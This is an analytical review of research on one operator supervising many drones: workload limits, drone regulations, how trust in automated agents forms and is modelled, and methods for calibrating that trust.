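The commander supervised 103 vehicles without attending to each one. Adams explained in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) that the commander picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. Software chose suitable vehicles for each play, and the vehicles planned their own routes and returned home when their batteries ran low. The plan that opened the mission on 16 November contained only eight plays, each for several vehicles. If the operator handles groups, the number of groups and the problems that arise in them limit the operator more than the number of drones does.

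Adams and colleagues collected data in twelve shifts lasting 1 to 3.5 hours. Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. The paper gives the overload share as 3.2 percent, although 377 divided by 12,181 is 3.1 percent. With one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

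Overload did not increase with the size of the swarm. One commander had the highest share of overload estimates, 9.5 percent, in a one-hour shift with 26 simulated vehicles in a hotel conference room, on a day when rain had stopped outdoor work. The equipment recorded no speech that day, so the estimates used an average value for speech load. Three days later, the same commander was overloaded for only 0.5 percent of a much longer shift with more than 80 real vehicles. The other commander had the longest spell of overload while the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles.

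Interviews after the exercise point to the same cause. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could no longer choose the vehicles, because it didn't distinguish real ones from simulated ones and could have launched a real drone next to people working in the launch area. The commander had to pick vehicles individually, which removed the advantage of commanding groups. At other times the displayed positions were half a minute out of date, and the same commander described the work as "flying blind". Vehicles launched together also blocked one another, and some needed the commander to intervene. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this interference, because it assumes that adding a drone doesn't create more work with the others.

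The low overload figure comes from two commanders who had helped to build the system over four years and used it for three to eight hours a week, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary trained operator would do. Other team members watched for safety, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on the commands. "One person" refers only to the person giving orders, and keeping the swarm working took many more people.

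The estimates are also less reliable than their number suggests. The headset had no eye tracker and no room for one, so the researchers could not measure visual load and used a constant from a model instead. Yet a swarm commander works mainly by looking, and one of the two commanders attributed 35 percent of their total workload to visual work, the largest share. Because the constant doesn't rise when the display gets crowded, it tends to pull the estimates towards the middle and hide both extremes. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values drawn from around the average. Noise readings were among the inputs to the estimates of both mental and listening load.

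The researchers had also trained the neural networks on a different task, in which people in a laboratory supervised one simulated aircraft. They tracked a target, watched gauges, managed fuel and answered the radio, and had to walk around a table to reach some of the screens. The thresholds of 25 and 60 came from that earlier work. Adams and colleagues argue that the estimates still rose and fell with what the commanders were doing, and their minute-by-minute accounts of the shifts mostly support this. The estimates are therefore useful for finding the hard moments in a shift, but this doesn't establish that 60 was the right threshold, and the 3 percent figure depends entirely on that threshold.

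The robots also had an easier job than an inspection drone, because they identified objects by reading printed tags, which cameras recognise reliably. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors might well increase the commander's workload. A learning agent that sometimes photographs the wrong insulator makes such errors, and nobody has yet run a comparable exercise with one.

### When the number changes in flight

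At Fort Campbell, the number of active vehicles rose and fell constantly as batteries ran down and the exercise put vehicles out of action. Most experiments keep the number fixed, but Hunt and colleagues tested what happens after it changes, in two online studies with 34 people.

In each trial of two studies, participants watched a seven-second clip of simulated drones in four colours flying across the screen together. One drone vanished partway through, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. In one study, 16 people saw 4 to 20 drones per clip, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the other, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones per clip, and the number changed by up to 16.

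After a small decrease in the number of drones, participants rated the workload as high as or higher than when the number had not changed. For example, eight drones felt harder after ten than after eight. After a small increase, they rated the workload the same or lower. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of a small change. Hunt and colleagues conclude that the feeling of a higher workload persists after a swarm shrinks a little, and that gradual growth helps people adapt. With changes of eight or more drones, the differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after large increases and improved slightly after large decreases.

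The researchers attribute the missing differences to a mental reset, in which a large enough jump removes the influence of what came before. This fits the data but isn't quite what they predicted. One version of their hypothesis was that larger jumps would move workload further from the no-change level, but the opposite happened.

The pattern may have a simpler explanation. Someone who has just answered 6 may answer 6 again when the next clip is only slightly easier, and someone who has just answered 3 may stay at 3 when it is slightly harder. Even if the load had already changed, ratings that lag in this way would be too high after small decreases and too low after small increases, as in the results. A big change would make people reconsider their rating. Small changes barely affected accuracy, which also suggests that the effect lies partly in the ratings. However, one participant described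 the smaller swarm as a chance to relax "after trying so hard", which sounds like real fatigue. Bodily signals recorded during the clips could help to distinguish fatigue from lagging ratings.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add drones a few at a time and use large changes to clear the lingering load, which for decreases would mean taking several drones away from a tired operator at once. The advice is plausible but rests on a narrow task. Participants gave no commands, and the researchers acknowledge that software would normally notice a missing drone. The clips lasted only seven seconds, so they can't show whether load lingers for the minutes or hours that matter in a real shift. Designers would need to know this to build software that removes drones when it detects overload, which a later section discusses.

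### Cockpits and regulations

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, from their own cockpits. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's acquisition office, warned a conference that operators were already overwhelmed by their workload. He also said that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be as simple as using a phone, which hides its complicated workings.

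People involved in the programme have previously suggested ratios of three to eight drones per fighter, but it isn't clear how many the Air Force now expects one pilot to manage. Cropsey offered a judgement without measurements, but the fan-out calculation shows why supervising drones is harder in a cockpit than at Fort Campbell, where the commander's only job was to command the swarm. If flying the fighter takes half of a pilot's time, an operator who could handle seven drones from a desk can handle only three. The share of time spent flying surely varies during a flight, and it is likely to be highest when the drones also need attention.

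Civil rules in the United States are much stricter. The eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the online text of the federal regulation on small drones, covers civil aircraft under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Section 107.35, in the version current in June 2026, forbids anyone to pilot more than one drone at a time. The same limit applies to visual observers, who help the pilot by keeping the drone in sight. It applies however good the autopilot is and however long the drone's neglect time. Operators can exceed the limit with a waiver, according to *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, a commentary by the law firm Rupprecht Law.

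A company flying under Part 107 needs a waiver before one pilot can supervise even two inspection drones, but that may soon change for longer flights. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. According to AirData, a drone-software company, the proposal creates the role of flight coordinator, effectively a supervisory control job, for a person who monitors flights, steps in when necessary and may oversee several aircraft at once. The agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule had been under federal review since July and had not yet appeared.

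## How trust in an agent forms and changes

An operator who supervises ten drones has no time to check every picture, so which ones get a second look depends largely on how much the operator trusts the agent. A 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See gives the usual definition of trust, as an attitude that depends on uncertainty and on having something to lose. Operators would not need trust if they could tell at a glance whether the agent had marked a picture correctly, or if they lost nothing when it was wrong.

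Trust can differ from reliance, and both can differ from reliability, the share of cases the agent gets right. When the rain began on the pothole flight, the agent's reliability fell but the operator's trust did not change. An operator who trusts the agent completely may still check everything because the client insists.

### Disposition, reputation and performance

Operators have some trust in an agent before the first flight. People differ in how readily they trust machines, which psychologists call dispositional trust. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, treat it as a personality trait that stays fixed during an experiment, and measure it beforehand with questionnaires. An agent's reputation can also affect early trust. In a 2018 experiment by Hafizoglu and Sen, people trusted a software partner significantly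 more when it came with a good reputation.

Once the work starts, trust depends most on what the agent does. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports correlations from a 2021 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Peter Hancock and colleagues. Trust correlated at 0.60 with a robot's performance, at 0.45 with attributes such as how open it was about its workings, and at 0.22 with the person's own characteristics. The paper gives the number of studies in the meta-analysis as 69 in one place and 142 in another, so the figures need some caution. Even a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about a third of the variation in trust (0.60² = 0.36).

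### Rank and a human face

An agent's manner can affect trust even when its performance stays the same. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024) tested two aspects of manner together, human likeness and rank. Thirty-one volunteers each completed 24 short missions, guiding simulated aircraft with an AI system's advice. The adviser appeared as one of six characters, three with human faces and a spoken greeting and three that looked like machines and stayed silent. Each wore one, two or three stars, and every participant held two, so the adviser could be a subordinate, an equal or a superior. All six had the same 10 percent false alarm rate and 10 percent miss rate.

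Participants accepted 1,688 of 8,195 recommendations, or about 21 percent. The odds of accepting were 1.56 times as high for a one-star adviser (a subordinate) as for a three-star one (a superior), and 0.68 times as high for a machine-like adviser as for a human-like one. Odds ratios look larger than the differences in acceptance rates they describe. If people accepted 20 percent of a superior's recommendations, an odds ratio of 1.56 would mean they accepted 28 percent of a subordinate's.

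The result on human-likeness is better supported than the result on rank, because participants clearly noticed the difference, rating the human-like characters 4.8 out of 7 for human-likeness and the others 2.0. When the researchers asked whether each adviser had seemed more like a leader or a follower, however, the average answers for all six lay between 3.75 and 3.95. Participants may therefore not have seen the stars as a sign of rank, although some mentioned them in their comments. The researchers also treated the 8,195 decisions as independent, though only 31 people made them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

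The study counted ignoring a recommendation or steering by hand as a lack of trust, but some operators may also have done so because they lacked time. In hard missions, with up to eight aircraft instead of four, the odds that operators accepted a recommendation fell by more than half.

Making an agent human-like may help trust more after the agent makes an error than before. In a 2016 study, Ewart de Visser and colleagues found that people initially trusted a human-like agent less than a plain computer, but lost less trust in it when it performed badly.

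### Questionnaires, clicks and bodily signals

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing methods of measuring trust into questionnaires, observations of behavior and physiological recordings. Only questionnaires ask about the attitude itself. A common one, by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, has 12 items, and many experimenters replace it with a single slider that takes a second or two to move. Rindfuss and colleagues found that their slider agreed fairly well with the 12-item questionnaire (an adjusted R² of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review, lists biased recall as a weakness of questionnaires. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, many questionnaires also mix questions about attitudes with questions about intentions.

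Behaviour leaves a record without interrupting anyone. Software can log how often an operator accepts the agent's answer, overrides it, or opens a case to check it. When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moves the operator:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an operator judges a crack to be 10 centimetres long, the agent reports 20, and the operator settles on 13. The operator has moved 3 of the 10 centimetres towards the agent's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A value of 0 means the operator ignored the agent, and 1 means the operator adopted its answer.

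Studies of this kind typically find that people move, on average, about 0.3 of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. This average can hide what individuals do, because someone who ignores the advice 70 percent of the time and adopts it fully 30 percent of the time also averages 0.3 without ever compromising. To study each person separately, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people make many similar estimates. Participants judged the mix of blue and orange in a display, received a recommendation and answered again. Most moved a roughly constant fraction of the way towards the recommendation, however far it was from their own estimate. An operator with this habit would shift their answer further for a wildly wrong reading than for a slightly wrong one.

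People's trust in an agent does not always match how much they rely on it. Wiegmann and colleagues found that people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. Schmitt and colleagues found a similar gap when people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and named it the "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust and reliance generally rise together, but how strongly varies widely because workload, risk and the surroundings also affect what people do. A drone operator's override rate is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of trust without knowing how busy the operator was.

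Bodily signals could in principle track trust continuously, but they are as ambiguous for trust as they are for workload. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance, a sign of less sweat, goes with higher trust in automation. Lower skin conductance also suggests lower mental load and less arousal, so a low reading from a drone operator could mean that the operator trusts the agent or has little to do.

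### Two attempts to read trust from the body

Rindfuss and colleagues tried to get around this by combining many signals. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that sorted satellite data into two classes, while also choosing places for the satellites to photograph. They could check the evidence for any case and disagree with the system. On four separate days they worked with four versions of the system, which were right 67 or 84 percent of the time and gave explanations in terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds the task paused and the participant moved a slider to report their trust, which produced 2,304 reports. Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen, while software logged clicks.

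The researchers fitted a model to five of the six trials in each session and tested it on the sixth. Averaged over ten such splits, the model accounted for 64 percent of the variation in the reports from the test trials, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each fitted model used about 320 of the 680 candidate measures.

This is a good result for people already in the model's training data. The test trials came from the same participants on the same days as the training trials, and some participants reported steadily high or steadily low trust, so the model could score well partly by recognizing individuals. It was least accurate when trust changed quickly. In one of the ten tests, the two participants whom the researchers singled out for extreme swings in trust had errors of 0.15 and 0.21, compared with an average of about 0.12. Accuracy also fell when the researchers left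 a whole person out of the training data. A company would need to record each new operator before using such a model. Rindfuss and colleagues concede that nobody would wear six kinds of sensor at work, and they have not yet tested how few would be enough.

Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) inferred trust from brain signals alone in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack, in a scenario set aboard the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy switched between 90 and 30 percent, and the students used a slider to report their trust whenever they wanted. A cap with 62 electrodes recorded their brain activity. For each student, the researchers built one model from signal strength in different brain regions, and others from how closely the rhythms of different regions were synchronised.

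The synchrony models usually did better, by 1 to 67 percent depending on the student. The best one, which used the frontal and central regions, had a smaller error than the signal-strength model for all ten students. The 67 percent gain is less impressive than it sounds because the signal-strength model did so badly for that student. The error fell by 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the signal-strength model's error must have been about 0.78, which is worse than always guessing the middle of the scale. For the other nine students, the best synchrony model reduced the error by about 0.1 at most, and by 0.03 or less for five of them. Each model had 30 predictors, and the students gave between 66 and 281 trust reports, so some models probably had too little data.

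Bales and colleagues report relative gains but not overall accuracy. Judging by their percentages, the signal-strength model was off by roughly 0.2 to 0.26 for five of the students, and synchrony lowered this error by at most 0.07. Synchrony also helped least for several of the students whose reports changed fastest. This weakness, also present in the supervision study, affects the moments that matter most, when an operator's trust is changing and software might need to respond.

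### Why failures weigh more than successes

People gain trust in small steps after successes and lose it in larger ones after failures. In Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, trust rose slightly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after it failed on the 26th and 40th trials.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how people's trust in software changed after each recommendation it made. Seventy-five people memorised pictures, then tried to pick each one out from a pair of similar pictures. In each of 40 trials the participant chose alone, received a recommendation from software that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, chose again, learned whether the final answer was correct, and rated their trust in the software. Wrong recommendations changed trust more than right ones did. The participant's own answers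 also mattered. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and a right one raised it more when the participant had first chosen wrongly. By the same logic, an inspection agent that misses a crack should lose less trust if the operator catches it than if the mistake reaches the client, even though the agent made the same error.

One reason for the imbalance is that people expect machines to be right. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human after seeing the same forecasting mistake. A failure by a usually reliable agent is also more surprising than a success, so it gives people more information about the agent. The Beta model can separate this effect of surprise from any extra weight that people give to failures.

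### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. One number, *a*, stands for the evidence in the agent's favour, and the other, *b*, for the evidence against it. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

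Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to *a*, and each failure adds a weight *w*ꜰ to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* reflect what the person believed before seeing the agent work. The starting values and the weights differ from person to person.

Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 2, and that a success has weight 1 and a failure weight 3.

| What happens | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
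| Start | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| One success | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| One failure instead | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Nine successes after the failure | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |

One failure lowers trust by about 0.20, and it takes nine successes to restore it. If failures also had weight 1, a failure would lower trust by 0.08, to 6/9 = 0.67, while a success would raise it by only 0.03. A failure would still change trust three times as much as a success, purely because the operator expected success. The extra weight on failures accounts for the other 0.12 or so.

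The number of successes needed to recover from one failure depends on the level of trust *t* before it:

*n* = (*w*ꜰ / *w*ₛ) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At 0.75 this gives 3 × 3 = 9, and at 0.9 it gives 3 × 9 = 27, so a highly trusted agent needs a much longer run without errors to regain its earlier level of trust.

Experience makes each event matter less. An operator with *a* = 60 and *b* = 20 also has a trust of 0.75, but one failure lowers it only to 0.72. Over a long period with an agent of constant reliability *r*, trust settles at

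*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*ꜰ)

For an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, trust settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, which matches the table because such an agent averages nine successes for each failure. At 80 percent reliability, trust settles at 0.57. These values are positions on a rating scale, not estimates of the agent's accuracy, so a trust of 0.75 in the first agent does not by itself show that the operator underrates it.

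### How well the model fits people

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. Participants kept the drones on course with a joystick and checked the drones' pictures for threats, but could see only one task at a time. Automatic alerts were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Each person completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each one.

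For each participant, the model started from the trust patterns of the other 38, then adjusted to that person's first ten trust ratings and to one rating every ten trials after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model. With only one rating every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085, so the model still needs occasional ratings from the operator. The comparison did not include a rule that simply repeats the person's latest rating, which might also do well because most participants' trust settled after the early trials.

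The model fit some people poorly. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" swung between higher and lower trust, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four people reported almost no trust at any point, whatever the drones did.

People may also differ in whether failures affect their trust more than successes do. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. The participants set how widely the formation spread, did sums at the same time, and reported each rise or fall in their trust. In the researchers' model, 32.6 percent were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, 8.2 percent were the reverse, and 59.2 percent gained and lost it at about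 the same rate.

Most people may still respond differently to failures and successes. They were sorted only by how long past trust persists in good and bad spells, and the model measures the strength of their response to performance separately. In the near-symmetric group, that strength was 24.2 for poor performance and 8.9 for good, so bad spells had almost three times the effect. For the group that was quick to lose trust, the same numbers were negative, which would mean that better searching lowered trust. That is hard to believe and suggests that the fitted numbers are a poor guide to what those people felt. The task also had no clear failures, only stretches in which the robots found survivors more slowly than before.

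The Beta model also makes the strong assumption that trust depends only on how many successes and failures a person has seen, not on their order. A failure followed by five successes therefore leaves trust at the same level as five successes followed by a failure. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that a robot's early successes raised trust more than later ones, which fits the model because each event moves trust less as evidence accumulates. The results of Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, fit less well. Eighty people searched a hidden grid alongside software agents that reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the objects they found. When the agents' ability varied from one trial to the next, a model that took account of earlier trials predicted trust better than one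 based only on the current agent. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people may give recent experience more weight, which the Beta model cannot represent.

Kalluri simulated the operators as well as the robots. Software characters with programmed rules for gaining and losing trust worked in teams of 2 to 10 with software robots. Trust was highest, at 73.2 out of 100, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where teams completed only 33.4 percent of their tasks. This result reflects the programmed rules, since no people took part. The rules included ways of repairing trust after a failure, and Kalluri concludes that these can outweigh the losses. Trust losses in the simulation were at most 0.55 times as large as the gains, compared with a benchmark of 1.5 times from studies of people, so the simulated operators were more forgiving than real ones in this respect. Experiments with people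 do show that they sometimes trust unreliable agents too much, as the next section explains.

### When the agent itself changes

Guo and Yang assume that the agent's ability stays constant, which they list as a limitation, and it is a serious one for learning agents. If the pothole agent judges 100 cases in dry weather for the operator in the table and gets 90 right, then *a* = 96 and *b* = 32, and trust is still 0.75. If it then rains and the agent gets five of the next ten cases wrong, the model predicts that trust falls only to 101/148 = 0.68. For a new operator who starts in the rain with *a* = 6 and *b* = 2, the same ten cases would take trust to 11/28 = 0.39. An experienced operator who saw the agent get half the cases wrong would surely lose more than 0.07, so in this case the long record makes the model lower trust too slowly.

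An engineer could make the model give less weight to old results, for example by multiplying *a* and *b* by 0.9 before adding each new one. Trust in the 90 percent agent would still average about 0.75 in dry weather, but it would drop to roughly 0.37 after ten rainy cases. However, trust would never become steady. Even after thousands of cases, a single failure in dry weather would lower it from 0.75 to 0.59, whereas most of Guo and Yang's participants reacted less as they gained experience. Instead of following either version of the model, people may keep one level of trust for dry weather and another for rain.

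Retraining changes the agent more abruptly, and direct evidence on how people respond is scarce. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) tracked people's trust in a robot that kept learning over five sessions, using one of three methods. Trust fell significantly only with fine-tuning, from 2.52 to 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning trains the robot on new examples and tends to erase what it learned before, so those participants probably watched the robot fail at things it had once done correctly. An operator would see the same if a retrained pothole agent began to make errors on long shadows it used to handle.

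## Matching trust to what the agent can do

Trust calibration means matching an operator's trust in an agent to how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. Losing some trust does no harm if the agent has got worse. An operator who sees a retrained agent fail on images with long shadows should check those images more often. The operator goes wrong only by missing the change or by doubting the rest of the agent's work too. Researchers have tried to calibrate trust with displays, warnings, training and promises from the agent, but some of these change how much trust operators report without changing how well the operators perform.

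### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Operators show over-trust when they accept a wrong answer from the agent, and under-trust when they reject a right one. *When to Trust the Machine*, a paper on simulating work with AI, attributes both errors to badly calibrated trust, although haste can also cause them.

Suppose two operators each review 100 pictures that an agent has labelled "cracked" or "sound". The agent is right about 80 of them. Both operators rate their trust in it at 70 out of 100.

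| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 62 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 18 |
| Final labels correct, of 100 | 80 | 80 |

With only two labels, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. Operator A accepts 16 of the agent's 20 errors, while operator B catches 18 of them but also rejects 18 correct answers. Both end with 80 correct labels, the same as the agent alone, so neither the trust rating nor the final score shows the difference between them. If rain cut the agent's accuracy to 50 percent and the operators kept the same habits, A would get about 58 labels right and B about 84. A general warning to be more sceptical would help A, but in dry weather it would probably make B reject more correct answers.

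Counting errors can still be unfair to an operator. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time does well to accept everything from an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, although one accepted answer in ten will be wrong. Okamura and Yamada therefore compare the agent's reliability, *P*ₐᵤₜₒ, with the operator's own success rate when working by hand, *P*ₘₐₙ. Over-trust occurs when

the operator rates the agent above themselves, but *P*ₘₐₙ > *P*ₐᵤₜₒ

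and under-trust when

the operator rates themselves above the agent, but *P*ₘₐₙ < *P*ₐᵤₜₒ.

Software can infer the first half of each condition from whether the operator uses the agent, without asking about trust. An operator who is right 86 percent of the time may expect little of an agent that is right half the time, but still hand it the work because they trust their own eyesight even less. This would be over-trust under Okamura and Yamada's definition, though the operator needs more confidence in their own work.

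### Showing the plan, the reasons and the doubts

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed that an agent's display should show what the agent is doing and intends to do, its reasons, and what it expects to happen, including how sure it is. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested such displays on people directing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, that the participant had to take into account.

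The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, by making wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display showed more. Their workload and response times did not increase.

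Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review of five such studies, breaks down part of this result. When the agent's first choice was right, participants accepted it 87 percent of the time if the display gave reasons, and 89 percent if it also showed uncertainty. Reasons had added 11 points to a rate of about 76 percent with the plans alone, so they accounted for nearly all the gain. This rate doesn't measure over-trust, however, because someone who accepted every recommendation would score 100 percent. Overall performance also rose, which is better evidence that the displays helped.

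The other studies in the review give less support for showing operators more information. In one by Selkowitz and colleagues, reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display added uncertainty. Participants in a study by Stowers and colleagues found the display with uncertainty less usable, the opposite of Mercado's result. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy, and in one version the agent gave the age of each report, such as fog seen an hour ago. This seems to have made the advice more ambiguous, presumably because participants had to guess whether the fog was still there. Bhaskara counts this among the studies in which extra information made performance worse. A display should therefore include a detail only if the operator can act on it.

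NASA's wildfire trial of 2024 doesn't settle the matter, because its assistant gave only sound advice and the reasons had no error to expose.

Learning agents pose a further problem for these displays. A planning program can list the factors it weighed, such as speed and sensor coverage, but a neural network that labels a picture has no such list. An explanation generated afterwards by other software may not match what the network did.

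### Confidence outside the training conditions

An agent that shows its uncertainty helps only if its figures are right, and a learned agent's figures can be badly wrong in conditions unlike its training. A network that sorts road pictures typically gives each label a score, *a* for "pothole" and *b* for "sound road", and converts the scores to a probability:

chance of a pothole = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

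Suppose the training pictures all came from dry roads, where dark patches with sharp edges were usually potholes. A real pothole might score *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, which gives 0.95. After rain, a puddle is darker and sharper than any pothole in the training set, so it might score 8 and 2, which gives 0.998. The agent is then surer about the puddle than about the pothole. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the network has no way to indicate that a picture is unlike anything it was trained on. (The scores are illustrative.)

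Engineers can check an agent's confidence against its accuracy before deployment, for example by counting how many of the answers it gave with 90 percent confidence were right. The check covers only the conditions in the test pictures, so an agent tested only on pictures taken in dry weather can pass and still be overconfident in the rain.

Many schemes for dividing decisions depend on this number. *Confidence-Based Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (Ibrahim, 2025), for instance, examines one that, like the earlier referral rule, leaves a decision to a person only when the AI's confidence is low. At the 0.87 threshold worked out for that earlier rule, the decision about the puddle would never go to the operator. An operator who saw the figure of 0.998 and believed it would also over-trust the agent, though that trust would seem justified.

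An independent record is a partial remedy. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), a presentation on fighter pilots and AI, Glenn Taylor of the company SoarTech proposed that a third party rate the agent from its past performance in similar situations. For road inspection, this could be a table of the agent's accuracy in dry, wet and dark conditions, filled in after repair crews have seen the road. An empty row for snow would show the operator that the agent's accuracy there is unknown. Taylor concluded that the best estimate would probably combine the agent's own assessment with the outside one.

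### A warning at the moment of over-trust

A correct reliability figure may still not change what the operator does. In Okamura and Yamada's pothole experiment, a gauge on the screen always showed the reliability of the automatic inspection, which began at 90 percent. After the sixth checkpoint in the main part of the flight, a thunderstorm darkened the picture and reliability dropped to 50 percent. At each checkpoint, participants chose automatic or manual inspection, having learned beforehand that people working by hand were right about 75 percent of the time.

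The software treated a participant's choice of automatic inspection during the storm as a sign of over-trust. If the participant had also chosen automatic at either of the previous two checkpoints, a cue appeared right after the choice. One group received no cues, and each of the other groups received a different cue.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in the storm |
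|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, the storm made no significant difference to how often people inspected by hand, despite the thunder, the dark picture and the gauge. All four groups with cues switched to manual significantly more often than before. But only the written message ("This choice might not be a good idea") made a significant difference compared with the group that had no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked best because it mentioned the choice, while the other cues were just alerts.

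The accuracy figures are consistent with the message helping only by making people switch to manual inspection. During the storm, manual inspections were right about 86 percent of the time and automatic ones 50 percent. A group that inspects 63 percent of checkpoints by hand should therefore get 0.63 × 86 + 0.37 × 50, or about 73 percent, right, which is close to the observed 72 percent. Even with the best cue, people left more than a third of the inspections to automation that was right only half the time. Differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant, but the message group was significantly better than the group without cues at telling potholes from sound road.

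Time pressure explains little of this reliance. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers expected them to spend 10 seconds flying between checkpoints, 10 seconds on each automatic inspection and 15 on each manual one. At that pace, participants could inspect about 14 of the 22 checkpoints manually.

Of the 194 participants, 78 flew the drone too far from the route to finish and were excluded from the analysis, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive. The remaining groups were also uneven, with 18 to 29 people in each. A bigger obstacle to practical use is that the researchers chose the agent's reliability and designed the pictures, so the software could be given in advance the cases where the operator was better than the agent. A real system would have to estimate how well each would do, and the agent's own confidence is a poor basis for that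 estimate when it is most needed.

Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that an operator may have good reasons other than accuracy to use automation, such as a second task that needs attention, so they propose multiplying *P*ₘₐₙ by a factor γ. With γ = 0.5, a *P*ₘₐₙ of 86 percent counts as 43, which is below the agent's 50, so the software would give no warning. Someone still has to choose γ, and too low a value would suppress warnings to a busy operator even when the agent's errors were serious.

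The continuous gauge failed here, but continually updated confidence information improved trust calibration in a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter. Mercado's displays also helped, perhaps because participants had to read the information to compare two plans, whereas the pothole gauge sat in a corner and people could press the button without looking at it.

### Training people to expect failures

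Training tries to set operators' expectations before they begin to over-trust the agent, whereas warnings come afterward. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared two kinds of training in 30 three-person teams that photographed ground targets with a simulated drone. Two members of each team were participants. The third, the pilot, was supposedly an AI agent but was really a researcher following a script in another room. Each team flew five 40-minute missions in a session of about seven hours.

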